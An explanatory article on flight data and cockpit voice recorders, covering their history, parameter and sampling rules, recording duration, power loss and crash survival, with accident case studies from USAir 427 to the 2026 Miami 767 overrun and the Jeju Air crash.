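# Flight data recorders in crash investigation: what recorded data shows, where it falls short, and what this means for autonomous aircraft

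## What flight recorders are and how investigators use them

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that stores information about a flight so that investigators can study it after an accident. Large airliners carry two kinds. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements of the aircraft's motion, controls and systems. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores cockpit speech, radio traffic and background sound, including warning tones and engine noise. Some newer types, such as the Boeing 787, carry two units that each do both jobs.

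Each quantity that an FDR stores, such as airspeed, rudder position or the state of a fuel switch, is called a parameter. Some aircraft also record the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls when this angle is too large. The sampling rate is the number of times a second the recorder stores a given parameter, and it limits how finely investigators can follow an event. For example, an aircraft landing at 158 knots travels about 270 feet between readings taken one second apart. A CVR usually has four channels, most for the crew's microphones and one for a microphone that picks up sound from the whole cockpit.

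Manufacturers normally mount recorders towards the tail, because the front of an aircraft tends to hit first and absorb much of the impact. Recorders are popularly called "black boxes", but their cases are bright orange with reflective strips so that searchers can spot them among wreckage. A battery-powered locator beacon sends sound pulses under water to help searchers find a recorder or wreck in the sea. Both recorders run on the aircraft's electricity and can stop when it fails. Newer aircraft therefore often have a recorder independent power supply, a battery that keeps the CVR running for about ten minutes after a power failure.

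Investigators can also use other data. Much aircraft equipment contains non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power but is not designed to survive a crash. Most airliners also broadcast their position, altitude and speed in ADS-B messages, which ground stations, satellites and other aircraft receive. Airlines routinely analyse data from normal flights to find hazards before they cause an accident, which is called flight data monitoring.

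The description so far assumes a crew in the cockpit. A remotely piloted aircraft has no pilot on board, and someone at a ground station flies or supervises it. An autonomous aircraft's own systems make flight decisions without a pilot approving each one. Some of those decisions may depend on a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects other aircraft. If such an aircraft crashes, investigators may want to do a replay, which means running the same software again on its recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same outputs.

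### How recorders came into airliners

The cockpit voice recorder was developed in response to the failures of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service. Two Comets crashed in Pakistan and India in 1953, and two more crashed off Italy in 1954. According to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*, one of the people who worked on the problem was David Warren, a jet-fuel specialist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratory in Melbourne. At a trade fair, Warren had seen the Minifon, a small machine that recorded on magnetised steel wire, and he had bought one to copy jazz records. A similar machine running in a Comet would have recorded the pilots' last words for investigators.

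Warren's superior told him to get back to fuels. A new manager, Tom Keeble, encouraged him to write the idea up, but his 1954 memorandum attracted little interest. After a year of unofficial trials, Warren had a working system, and an instrument maker, Tych Mirfield, built the full prototype for a low fee. It held four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings on a continuous loop. New sound erased the oldest, so only the latest stretch would remain after a crash. Voice recorders still work this way.

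The Australian authorities did not want Warren's recorder. The Department of Civil Aviation saw "little immediate use" for it, the air force predicted "more expletives than explanations", and the pilots' federation objected to pilots being listened to. In 1958, Sir Robert Hardingham of Britain's Air Registration Board visited the laboratory, saw a demonstration and had Warren sent to London. British officials announced soon afterwards that they might require aircraft to carry recorders for instrument readings, according to *David Warren*, an account by DST Group, Australia's defence science agency. American authorities declined a demonstration.

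Warren added voices to flight recorders, and the idea of keeping them on the same wire as the instrument readings. DST Group overstates this by calling his machine the world's first flight recorder. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had already set a July 1958 deadline for airlines to fit data recorders, without sound, to large aircraft that flew above 25,000 feet.

Voice recording remained contentious until 1960, when a Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea near Mackay in Queensland, killing everyone on board. According to Museums Victoria, the judge at the inquiry announced that Australian aircraft had to carry both kinds of recorder. DST Group say only that he strongly recommended recorders, which is more likely because an inquiry advises and the regulator makes the rule. Both organisations say that Australia then became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory. Its airlines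 bought American recorders, which tended to fail in crashes. Meanwhile, the British firm S. Davall & Sons successfully sold a wire recorder based on Warren's work, which his laboratory had never patented.

### Who investigates, and what they publish

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigation. The state where the accident happened leads the investigation. The states that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the operator's home state, may each appoint a representative. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Courts decide blame and liability, and many countries restrict by law what courts and the public may do with cockpit recordings.

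Under Annex 13, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within 12 months. The preliminary report gives facts but does not state a cause, even when a recorded number seems to point to one. AccuWeather described a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US investigating agency, on a Frontier Airlines aircraft that hit the runway at 2.2 times the force of gravity. The airline counts anything above 1.8 as a hard landing, but the report did not determine what caused the accident. The final report does give a cause. For example, after a Red Air jet ran off a Miami runway in June 2022, the NTSB's final report gave the probable cause as a structural failure in the left main landing gear, following ineffective damping of a wheel vibration.

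Recorder specialists are one of several teams in a crash investigation. After a regional jet and a helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the NTSB's preliminary report listed groups for air traffic control, aircraft performance and survival factors, among others. The flight recorder group had four subgroups, one for each recorder on the two aircraft.

### The steps of recorder work, and the Miami overrun

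Investigators work in a fixed order. They recover the recorders, read them out, decode the contents, align the recordings with one another, reconstruct the flight and infer the causes. An early mistake carries through to the end. If an analyst converts a raw number to the wrong speed while decoding, the reconstruction will be wrong too, however carefully it is done.

A recent accident shows the whole sequence. On 6 September 2026, a Boeing 767 freighter flown by the cargo airline 21 Air for Amazon landed on runway 30 at Miami, ran off the end and struck two vehicles. Five people on the ground died and three were seriously injured, while the two pilots had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026). The NTSB led the investigation and included as parties the organisations with technical knowledge of the flight, among them Boeing, the engine maker GE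 Aerospace, 21 Air, the airport authority and unions for the pilots and controllers. Several parties have an interest in the outcome, which is one reason the NTSB alone determines the probable cause.

Recovery was simple because the wreck lay on land. Investigators took both recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington for readout, which means copying the data from a recorder's memory. On 9 September, three days after the accident, the NTSB (2026) announced that the CVR held more than two hours of good sound on four channels. The FDR held about 54 hours of data and more than 400 parameters. The 54 hours include earlier flights, so investigators can compare how the same aircraft landed on other days.

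An FDR's data comes out as a long string of bits. To decode it, analysts need the data frame layout, a document that specifies which bits hold which parameter and how to convert them to physical units. The number 2,048 in a twelve-bit slot might be a heading of 180 degrees or half the travel of a control surface, and analysts can't tell which without the layout. Sound recordings have no equivalent document, so a group of specialists listens to them and agrees on a written transcript. The NTSB had not yet done this when it published its first summary, which is why the summary has cautious entries such as "sounds consistent with autopilot disconnect".

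The NTSB published a separate timeline for each recorder. The table puts the last 41 seconds side by side, with groundspeeds in knots.

| Seconds before that recording ended | Cockpit voice recorder | Flight data recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | A pilot calls for flaps 30 | |
| 36 | Automated callout of "ten" | |
| 31 | Sound similar to touchdown | |
| 30 | | Nose and right main gear touch down, 158 |
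| 23 | | Brakes on, 146 |
| 19 | | Left main gear touches down, 134 |
| 15 | A pilot calls for a go-around | Brakes off, throttles advance to go-around thrust, 120 |
| 11 | | Throttles back to idle, brakes on again, 117 |
| 10 | Sound similar to leaving the pavement | |
| 7 | | Accelerations change markedly, 96 |
| 0 | Recording ends | Recording ends, 65 |

A go-around means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Each column counts back from the end of its own recording, and the two recorders may not have stopped at the same instant. The NTSB warned that it had not precisely synchronised them. The call and the throttle movement appear to coincide, but touchdown is at 31 seconds in one column and 30 in the other. If those entries mark the same moment, the throttles moved about a second before the call, though even that order is uncertain because the times are rounded to whole seconds. The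 order matters for understanding the crew, since a call followed by thrust would look like a shared procedure, while thrust followed by a call could mean that one pilot acted and the other caught up. Specialists align the recordings using events that both recorders captured. When a pilot transmits by radio, for instance, the CVR records the words and the FDR records the press of the transmit key.

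Investigators use the aligned readings to reconstruct the aircraft's path through the air and along the ground. Even the published summary has enough data for a rough version of this. The automated callouts of "one thousand" and "five hundred" feet came 14 seconds apart, so the aircraft was descending at about 2,100 feet a minute, roughly twice the usual limit for a stable approach. Touchdown came five seconds after the "ten" callout, and at its speed the aircraft covered more than 1,300 feet of runway in that time. If it slowed evenly between the published speeds, it then rolled about 3,600 feet before the throttles went forward.

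According to the preliminary report at the start of October, the aircraft touched down nearly three quarters of a mile past the threshold, and the captain tried to abort the landing with 930 feet of pavement left (Skores and Muntean, 2026, *Amazon Air cargo plane flew past nearly half of Miami runway before*). At the recorded speeds, the 767 covered around 800 feet in the four seconds before the throttles returned to idle. If the 930 feet are measured from the start of the attempt to abort, the crew resumed braking with little more than 100 feet of runway left.

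Within three days, investigators had a firm outline of events: a fast and steep approach, a long landing, late and interrupted braking, and a go-around that the crew abandoned within seconds of starting it. The causes are harder to determine. The FDR data gave no indication that the speed brakes (wing panels that put the aircraft's weight on its wheels) or the thrust reversers had deployed. *NTSB reveals Air Boeing 767 crew attempted go-around before over-running Miami runway* (Corry, 2026) states that the crew did not deploy them. However, the published timeline has no lever positions, so it does not show whether the crew never selected these devices or selected them and got no response. The left main gear also touched down 11 seconds after the right, and the timeline does not show whether that delay affected either device.

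The CVR left a similar gap, because it could not record why the captain continued the landing despite warnings about speed. More than a minute before touchdown, one pilot cautioned that they were too fast, then kept commenting on the speed without getting a consistent reply. The September summary did not identify the speakers, as The Standard's *Pilot pressed on with landing despite warnings in Miami cargo crash* noted. The preliminary report attributed the warnings to the first officer, according to CBS News' *First officer warned that Amazon cargo plane was coming in too fast* (2026). Inexperience is one possible reason the captain continued, since the public radio station WLRN (2026) reported that the captain had qualified on the 767 only in May. Investigators looked to crew interviews to fill some of the gaps, according to AviationPros' *Amazon 767 Didn’t Take Usual Steps To Slow Before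 Miami Crash*.

An air traffic controller failed to warn the pilots of possible strong tailwinds, although regulations required it, according to Scripps News' *Federal report says pilots weren't warned about wind before Amazon cargo plane* (2026). The table gives speeds over the ground, which a tailwind raises knot for knot without changing the airspeed that the pilots see on their instruments. To determine how much of the excess speed came from the wind and how much from the way the crew flew the approach, investigators need the full data, which includes far more than the few readings in the summary.

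Based on Michigan Public's *Cargo jet tried to abort unsteady landing before Miami crash* (2026), the final report, with the cause and any recommendations, is likely to take until September 2027 or later. It may also address Miami's lack of beds of lightweight, crushable material to stop aircraft that overrun the runway, which more than 120 US airports have. Neither recorder has any bearing on that issue.

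## Deciding what to record, how often and for how long

A flight recorder gives investigators only the data that someone chose to record before the flight. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators decide which parameters to record, how often to sample each one, and how many hours of data to keep before overwriting the oldest. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the minimum for all three. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them, and most of its recommendations on recorders followed investigations that lacked enough data.

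### Which parameters

The FDR on United Airlines flight 585 recorded five parameters, compared with more than 400 on the 767 freighter that overran the runway at Miami. Flight 585, a Boeing 737, was turning towards the runway at Colorado Springs on 3 March 1991 when it rolled right, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically, killing all 25 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), the recorder stored altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the moments when a pilot pressed the radio key. It did not record pitch, roll, engine thrust, the cockpit controls or the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The NTSB published its report in 1992 without a probable cause.

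On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, another 737, rolled left and dived into a hillside on its way into Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Its FDR stored 13 parameters, according to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999). The additions included roll, pitch, engine readings and the position of the control column, but the FDR again did not record the positions of control surfaces such as the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. The rudder became the main suspected cause of both crashes.

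The required parameters described the aircraft's path and speed because for decades the NTSB had mostly dealt with wind shear, overruns on take-off and aircraft that flew into the ground under control. Few accidents had involved a sudden loss of control in roll or yaw. When the NTSB wrote to the FAA in 1995, 79 percent of the 737s on the US register still had to record only the five basic parameters.

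Investigators therefore inferred the rudder's movements from how the aircraft had turned. Boeing had a method for this, called kinematic analysis, from its flight tests, and the NTSB wrote its own version to check Boeing's results. Analysts draw smooth curves through the recorded heading, pitch and roll. The slope of each curve gives a rate of rotation, and how quickly the slope changes gives an angular acceleration. Analysts then use Newton's laws to calculate the forces and turning moments on the aircraft from the accelerations, and an aerodynamic model to find the control positions that would produce them.

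Heading was the weak point because the recorder stored it only once a second. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are three readings taken Δt seconds apart, the simplest estimate of the angular acceleration is (h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃) / Δt². At one reading a second, each estimate spans two seconds, long enough for a rudder to swing to its limit and back. The calculation also magnifies small errors, so if each heading is off by up to a quarter of a degree, the acceleration can be off by one degree per second squared. Analysts could also join the recorded points with different curves, and the NTSB found that each curve gave a different history of rudder movement.

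The NTSB came to prefer simulation, which works in the opposite direction. Its analysts assumed a set of control movements, calculated the resulting flight and adjusted the movements until the calculation matched the recorded data. This avoids the curve-fitting, but a good match shows only that the assumed movements are possible. The result also depends on how the surrounding air was moving, which nobody had measured in either accident. USAir 427 had flown through the wake of a Boeing 727, and United 585 had probably met strong winds and turbulence.

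A 1996 incident showed how much a recorder could miss between two readings. Eastwind Airlines flight 517, also a 737, yawed and rolled to the right while descending towards Richmond, Virginia, before the captain regained control. Both pilots remembered the captain pressing hard on the left rudder pedal. The NTSB thought the rudder had moved right in response. Boeing proposed instead that a fault in the yaw damper, which makes small automatic rudder corrections, had cleared itself and that the pilots had then pressed the right pedal. This explanation required the nose to swing briefly to the left, and Boeing placed that swing between two heading readings.

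The NTSB couldn't disprove the swing, and both sides' simulations matched the recorded heading to within one degree. It rejected Boeing's version on other grounds. The pilots would have had to react within about a quarter of a second, but the same captain took 0.6 seconds on a later test flight, despite expecting the event. They would also have had to misremember a light touch on the right pedal as a hard push on the left. These are good arguments, but investigators needed them only because the FDR did not record the rudder or the pedals.

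Engineers found the mechanism through bench tests. Hydraulic power moves a 737's rudder, and a valve with two slides, one inside the other, controls the fluid. In October 1996, the NTSB ran tests in which a sudden temperature difference jammed the outer slide. Boeing's engineers reviewed the results, then ran their own tests and found that if the outer slide jammed far enough off centre, a hard push on a pedal could carry the inner slide past its intended stop and drive the rudder the wrong way.

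In March 1999, four and a half years after the crash, the NTSB gave this as the most likely explanation for USAir 427. The investigation had required two public hearings and what the NTSB called "an extremely long series of tests", but investigators never found physical evidence of a jam in the valves. The NTSB issued a revised report and probable cause for United 585 in 2001, ten years after that accident.

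Less than eight weeks after USAir 427, an ATR 72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, and investigators moved much faster. Its FDR stored 98 parameters, which showed the flaps retracting and the angle of attack rising to 5 degrees. The autopilot then disconnected, and within a quarter of a second the ailerons, the wing panels that roll an aircraft, had swung almost to their limit. The NTSB identified the key events within hours of receiving the recorder and issued urgent recommendations within days. Investigators knew from the start what they had to explain, but the readings did not show why the ailerons had moved, and the investigation was still open the following February.

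More parameters also help investigators discard theories. When both engines of a Saab 340 failed over Louisiana in February 1994, a fault in the propeller system was a plausible cause, because similar propellers had failed on another type of aircraft. The FDR stored 128 parameters, including the positions of the power levers, which showed that the crew had moved the levers into a range that the flight manual forbids in the air.

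The 737 cases also exposed a false assumption in the rules, which let an aircraft with conventional controls record the position of either the cockpit control or the surface it moved, provided that analysts could work out one from the other. They can't do this when a valve jams, so the NTSB asked for both. Even both positions may not be enough. In a ground test of a simulated jam, an NTSB participant pressed the left pedal, but it pushed back and rose to its stop however hard they pressed. An FDR that stored only positions would have recorded the same data if a pilot had pressed the right pedal. A force sensor on the pedals would distinguish the two cases, and the NTSB asked for control forces to be recorded as well.

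The FAA responded with a new rule in July 1997. The table shows how the US minimum for airliners grew.

| Aircraft | Minimum number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Design approved before October 1969 and aircraft built before late May 1989 | 5, then 11 from May 1995 |
| Design approved after October 1969, or aircraft built after late May 1989 | 17 |
| Built after October 1991 | 31 |
| All existing aircraft, under the 1997 rule | At least 18, by August 2001 |
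| Built after August 2000, under the 1997 rule | 57 |
| Built after August 2002, under the 1997 rule | 88 |

The 1997 rule added a requirement for existing aircraft to record both control inputs and surface positions. The NTSB welcomed this but still classed the FAA's response as unacceptable. Existing aircraft did not have to record control forces, angle of attack, or the positions of the flaps and thrust reversers. The deadlines were also later than the NTSB had wanted, which was for every 737 to record the most urgent parameters by the end of 1995. When a MetroJet 737 had another upset in February 1999, investigators learned that the airline did not plan to upgrade the aircraft's recorder until March 2001.

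Cost was the main argument for adding parameters slowly. One supplier told the NTSB in 1995 that each extra parameter on an older aircraft cost about $1,000. The sensor was only $200 to $400 of that, and the rest was wiring and labour, because each sensor needed its own wires to the recording system. Newer aircraft have a digital data bus, a shared channel that already carries readings from many sensors, so adding a parameter is easier. The NTSB estimated that the full upgrade would cost $25,000 to $70,000 for an older aircraft, or less than 7 cents per passenger over ten years of service.

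### How often to sample

An FDR can record the right parameter but sample it too rarely to capture an event. Suppose it samples a switch once a second and records "on" at 10 seconds and "off" at 11. The switch moved at some point in that second, but this parameter can't show exactly when. If someone turned the switch off and on again between two readings, the FDR would not record it. If only one reading is "off", the switch may have been off for an instant or for almost two seconds. More generally, a state that appears in n consecutive readings lasted between n − 1 and n + 1 sampling intervals.

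For the same reason, if two parameters both change within the same second, the readings can't show which changed first.

An FDR must also sample a steady oscillation more than twice per cycle to record it correctly. If it samples less often, the readings fit a slower oscillation that never took place. For example, if a rudder swung left and right twice a second and the FDR sampled its position twice a second, the rudder would appear motionless in the data, because every reading would catch it at the same point in its swing.

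These limits mattered after American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York on 12 November 2001. The Airbus A300 had just taken off from Kennedy airport when its tail fin and rudder broke away. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The FDR showed the rudder reversing direction four times in the final seconds, so investigators needed to know exactly how far and how fast it had moved, and whether the pedals had moved first.

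The FDR stored the rudder and pedal positions twice a second. The rudder could move at 39 degrees a second, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003). At the aircraft's speed of 250 knots, it could travel no more than 9.3 degrees either side of centre, so it could go from centre to its limit in 0.24 seconds. A full swing from centre to the limit and back, or from one limit to the other, would take 0.48 seconds and could fit between two readings.

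The stored readings were also distorted. As the NTSB explained in January 2002, the aircraft averaged some signals to keep the needles on the cockpit displays from jumping about, and the FDR received the averaged signals. Averaging barely changes slow movements but flattens quick ones. If a filter averages over one second, a rudder that jumps to 9 degrees for a third of a second and then returns will appear to have moved only 3 degrees. Sampling more often would not have helped, because the extra readings would have come from the same averaged signal.

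Before investigators could use the stored positions, they had to check them against other recorded data and engineering simulations to reconstruct what the FDR was supposed to supply. The NTSB said in 2003 that this had delayed findings critical to the probable cause. It adopted its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), almost three years after the crash. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* attributes the loss of the tail to rapid and inappropriate full-rudder movements by the pilot.

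The filter should not have been there. In 1994, after three accidents involving Boeing 767s, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep filtered control positions out of recorders. The FAA surveyed eight other manufacturers, reported no problem and said its 1997 rule prohibited filters. The NTSB accepted this and closed the matter in 2000. After flight 587, Airbus told investigators about the filter. The FAA then admitted that its survey had not properly defined filtering and that some manufacturers had not answered in full. A second survey found filtered data on the Airbus A310 and A300-600 and the Boeing 747-400. A manufacturer can appear to comply with a parameter list while storing the wrong values. Testers can detect this by moving the control surface as fast as it will go and comparing the recording with the real movement.

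The longer parameter lists partly caused the low sampling rates. An FDR stores a fixed number of words per second, each typically twelve bits long. With 256 words a second and 88 parameters, an FDR has on average fewer than three words a second for each parameter, and some parameters, such as vertical acceleration, need eight. The NTSB wrote in 2003 that the limited FDRs of 1997 had forced manufacturers to sample fast-moving parameters too slowly, but that newer memory had made this unnecessary. By then, a European standards group was recommending 16 readings a second for control inputs and surfaces. At that rate, the rudder of flight 587 could have moved no more than 2.4 degrees between readings.

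### How long to keep the recording

The 1997 rule required FDRs on new aircraft to hold at least 25 hours of data. CVRs kept only 30 minutes when they became compulsory in the United States in 1966, and the one on USAir 427 still held just under 31 minutes in 1994. The FAA later raised the minimum to two hours, and *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised it to 25 hours for new aircraft.

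A two-hour recording is usually enough to investigate a major crash, because the crash cuts the power and the CVR stops with the relevant sound still in memory. In less serious events, the power stays on and the CVR keeps recording over older sound. The crew may fly on for hours, land and leave the aircraft switched on, or not realise that anything serious has happened. A short recording time therefore most hinders investigations of near-accidents, where everyone survives and there is still time to prevent a worse event.

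The best-known case of overwritten cockpit audio is Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320. On 7 July 2017, its crew was cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco but lined up with the parallel taxiway, where four airliners were standing. The aircraft descended to about 100 feet and passed over two of them before it began to climb. By the time Air Canada's managers understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the approach. The NTSB knew where the aircraft had been but had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen, said or decided during the approach.

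*A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that the notification took 46 hours. A 25-hour CVR would have kept the recording of the approach only if the aircraft had been switched on for less than 25 of those hours. The NTSB accepted that 25 hours would not save every recording, because some reports arrive after that.

The two tables in the NTSB's 2018 report on the problem list 34 cases, though the report is usually cited for 14 overwritten recordings since 2003. In 17 cases, the CVR erased the relevant sound while the aircraft remained in operation after the event, and in the other 17 it did so before the flight ended. Eleven of these in-flight losses followed encounters with turbulence, after which a crew may well continue for hours to the destination. In 2017, 56 percent of US flights lasted more than two hours.

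Even a two-hour cockpit voice recorder (CVR) would not have captured the crew's distraction on Northwest Airlines flight 188. In October 2009, the crew flew past their destination, Minneapolis, after 77 minutes without radio contact. The NTSB blamed conversations and activities unrelated to the flight but couldn't establish how the distraction began or why it lasted so long. The CVR held 30 minutes, and the flight continued for 131 minutes after the crew realised where they were. A two-hour recording would have started 11 minutes after they realised.

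The cheaper remedy is for the crew to switch off the CVR after landing. The NTSB asked for this after a cargo aircraft had a control fault in 2002 and its CVR kept running for at least 90 more minutes. The FAA advised airlines to add the step to their checklists. The 14 cases since 2003 suggest that this was not enough, probably because a checklist can't help a crew who don't know they have had a reportable event.

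The NTSB (2024) listed another 14 investigations since 2018 in which cockpit sound had been lost, including seven in 2023 into runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. The latest was Alaska Airlines flight 1282. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of this Boeing 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cabin lost pressure, the cockpit door opened, and the pilots had trouble communicating with the cabin crew and controllers. The crew landed safely, but the CVR recorded over the sound of the event. That sound would have been little help in explaining why the plug came off, but the NTSB wanted it to establish which warnings sounded and what the pilots could hear.

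The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards under the Chicago Convention, and the European Union already required cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) to store 25 hours of audio. Their requirement applies to aircraft built since January 2021 with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kilograms. The US rule also covers lighter aircraft if they must carry a CVR. It applies to airliners built from 16 May 2025, while some heavier business and charter aircraft have until February 2027 and lighter ones until February 2029.

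The FAA found that a 25-hour CVR for a new aircraft costs between nothing and $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Over 20 years and about 30,000 new aircraft, it put the total at up to $150.7 million before discounting. Refitting an existing aircraft costs more because the owner has to buy a whole new unit, which the FAA assumed would cost $25,000. Equipment alone would cost about $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft the FAA estimated were in the existing fleet. The FAA left refitting out of the rule partly because of this cost.

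The total cost depends on which aircraft one counts. The NTSB counted only aircraft that must carry both an FDR and a CVR and found about 13,500, which would lower the equipment cost to about $338 million. L3Harris, which makes flight recorders and would stand to sell some of the replacements, counted 8,243 commercial aircraft. Both argued that installation would add little to the cost because the new unit often fits where the old one was. The FAA replied that some aircraft would need more work.

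Congress had by then settled much of the argument with a law of May 2024, which requires existing airliners to have 25-hour CVRs by 16 May 2030. In August 2026, the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* confirmed that this duty applies without any further rule. The NTSB nevertheless wrote in 2026 that existing aircraft would keep two-hour CVRs unless their owners chose to upgrade, which describes the FAA's rule but omits the law. The law covers only aircraft that airlines operate and others designed for airline service with 30 or more seats, while the NTSB wants a refit for every aeroplane that must carry both a CVR and a flight data recorder.

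### What limits recording now

Memory is no longer the main constraint. A modern FDR might store 1,024 12-bit words each second, four times the rate at issue in 1997. At that rate, 25 hours of data takes about 138 megabytes. Four channels of sound, each stored without compression at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, would take about 11.5 gigabytes over the same period, which is still a small amount for modern memory. Storage could become a constraint again if autonomous aircraft have to keep the output of cameras and other sensors.

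For conventional aircraft, installation, certification and pilots' consent limit what can be recorded more than the recorder itself does. A parameter needs a sensor and a path for its signal, and most of the $1,000 in the 1995 estimate was for wiring and labour. Each change also needs certification, which is a regulator's approval of the design. The FAA gave lighter aircraft until 2029 because their manufacturers needed time to revise their certification plans, even though suitable CVRs were already on sale. Pilots' unions objected to recording 25 hours of cockpit sound on privacy grounds, and they have long opposed cockpit cameras.

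## Keeping the recording through a crash and finding it

A recorder with the right parameters and plenty of memory can still leave investigators without the data they need. It may lose power in flight, break or burn in the crash, or sink where nobody can find it. Engineers have a separate defence against each of these problems, since a stronger case, for example, doesn't help if the recorder stopped before the impact.

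### Power loss: Jeju Air flight 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 arriving from Bangkok landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, slid off the runway and hit an embankment that held landing antennas. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. The wreck was on land, and searchers soon recovered both recorders. However, the recordings had ended at 08:58:50, 4 minutes and 7 seconds before the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57, according to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025). At the last reading, the aircraft was flying at 161 knots at a pressure altitude of 498 feet. The missing minutes cover the turn back to the airport and the landing with the wheels up, the events investigators most needed to explain.

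South Korean investigators noticed on 4 January that the CVR had stopped early, but they waited for the NTSB to check before announcing it (The Korea Times, 2025). The NTSB found that both recorders had stopped.

The most likely reason is how an airliner powers its recorders. Each engine on a 737 turns a generator, which normally feeds one of two main supply lines. If one generator fails, the other can feed both lines. If both fail and the crew have not started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail with its own generator, only the battery is left. The battery powers a few essentials, such as the captain's instruments and a radio, but not the recorders.

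The timing at Muan fits a failure of both main power lines. The two recorders are separate units, so a fault inside one would not have stopped the other. The aircraft's ADS-B messages stopped at the same time, and AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* cites this as support for a total electrical failure. The failure was probably not total, because the pilots made a mayday call six seconds after the recorders stopped. At least one radio still had power, presumably from the battery.

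It is less clear why both generators would have stopped supplying power. The pilots had reported a bird strike, and investigators found duck feathers and blood in both engines. In January 2025, Jung Yoon-sik, a professor of aviation operations, argued in Asiae's *Black box storage becomes difficult when both engines fail* that both engines must have failed, since one working engine would have kept the recorders running. An investigators' update from July 2025 contradicts this. The board withheld it after the victims' families objected, but Reuters obtained a copy. According to the Reuters story, carried by Arab News as *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025), the left engine was less damaged and shut down 19 seconds after the bird strike. The right engine surged and gave off flames and black smoke, but still produced enough output for flight.

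A source told Reuters that the pilots had shut down the left engine, and cited the CVR, computer data and a switch from the wreckage as evidence. If the CVR recorded the shutdown, the shutdown happened before 08:58:50, and the loss of the left generator may have ended both recordings. In that case, the right generator must already have been offline or have failed to take over. A generator disconnects itself if its engine turns too slowly, so a damaged engine might produce thrust but no electricity. This is only a possibility because, as the former NTSB investigator Greg Feith pointed out, the update did not describe the systems connected to either engine.

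A recorder independent power supply would have filled much of the gap at Muan. This battery switches on automatically and powers the CVR and the cockpit area microphone for ten minutes, more than twice the length of the gap. Investigators would have heard the pilots' conversation, the warning horns and perhaps the clicks of switches and levers up to the impact.

Investigators would still have had no flight data, because the battery does not power the FDR. Powering the FDR alone would achieve little, since the sensors and the unit that collects their readings also need electricity. Investigators would have lacked engine speeds, hydraulic pressures and the position of the landing gear lever. A recording of a pilot calling for the landing gear would not show whether anyone moved the lever or whether the gear failed to respond.

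The aircraft lacked the battery because of its age. US rules require one on airliners built since April 2010, and the manufacturer delivered this 737 to Ryanair in September 2009. The South Korean rule covers aircraft introduced after 1 January 2018, and Jeju Air leased this one in February 2017. Jung told Asiae that refitting older aircraft was expensive, because the airline would have to replace other equipment before a backup battery could power the recorder. Another professor said the crew would have struggled to start the auxiliary power unit in three or four minutes. A start usually takes a minute or two, but the crew would have had to think of it while handling damaged engines close to the ground.

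Investigators had known about this weakness for decades. In 1998, a fire on Swissair flight 111 stopped both recorders more than five minutes before the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia. Canadian investigators then asked for backup batteries, and for each recorder to draw power from a different generator. In January 2002, both engines of a Garuda Indonesia 737 flamed out in a thunderstorm over Java, and both recorders failed with them, according to Claims Journal (2025). Almost everyone on board survived the landing in a river, so investigators could interview the crew, which was impossible at Muan because both pilots died.

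The South Korean board had promised a final report by June 2026 but missed that date, and it had not published an interim report either, according to NewsTomato's *(단독)기약 없는 무안참사 보고서…사조위 위원장도 3개월째 공석* (2026). The government had moved the board from the transport ministry to the prime minister's office because critics said the ministry was investigating itself over the concrete in the embankment. The board said it would try to finish by the end of the year. In July it gained a new chair and several new members, including Jung, according to 정's *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수* (2026).

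The crash still had no formal cause in late August, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). Families were still demanding the truth at the end of October, according to 이데일리's *제주항공 참사 재수색 마무리…김포공항 보관 잔해서도 유해 추정물 발견* (2026). The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026) explains that relatives of 53 victims are also suing Boeing in the United States, hoping the court will make it hand over records on how the 737-800's systems behave after a bird strike. Those records might help explain the power failure, but they can't replace the four minutes missing from the recording.

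### Impact, fire and water

Most of a flight recorder is ordinary electronics that a crash may destroy, but the crash-protected memory unit has to survive. This unit is a small stack of memory chips inside a thick steel or titanium shell. A layer of insulation separates the chips from the shell, often with a material that absorbs heat as it melts or gives off water.

Manufacturers test the unit to ED-112A, a 2013 standard from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. The FAA also refers to it when approving recorders. The standard's main survival tests are as follows.

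| Hazard | Test |
|---|---|
| Impact shock | A pulse that peaks at 3,400 times the force of gravity and lasts 6.5 milliseconds |
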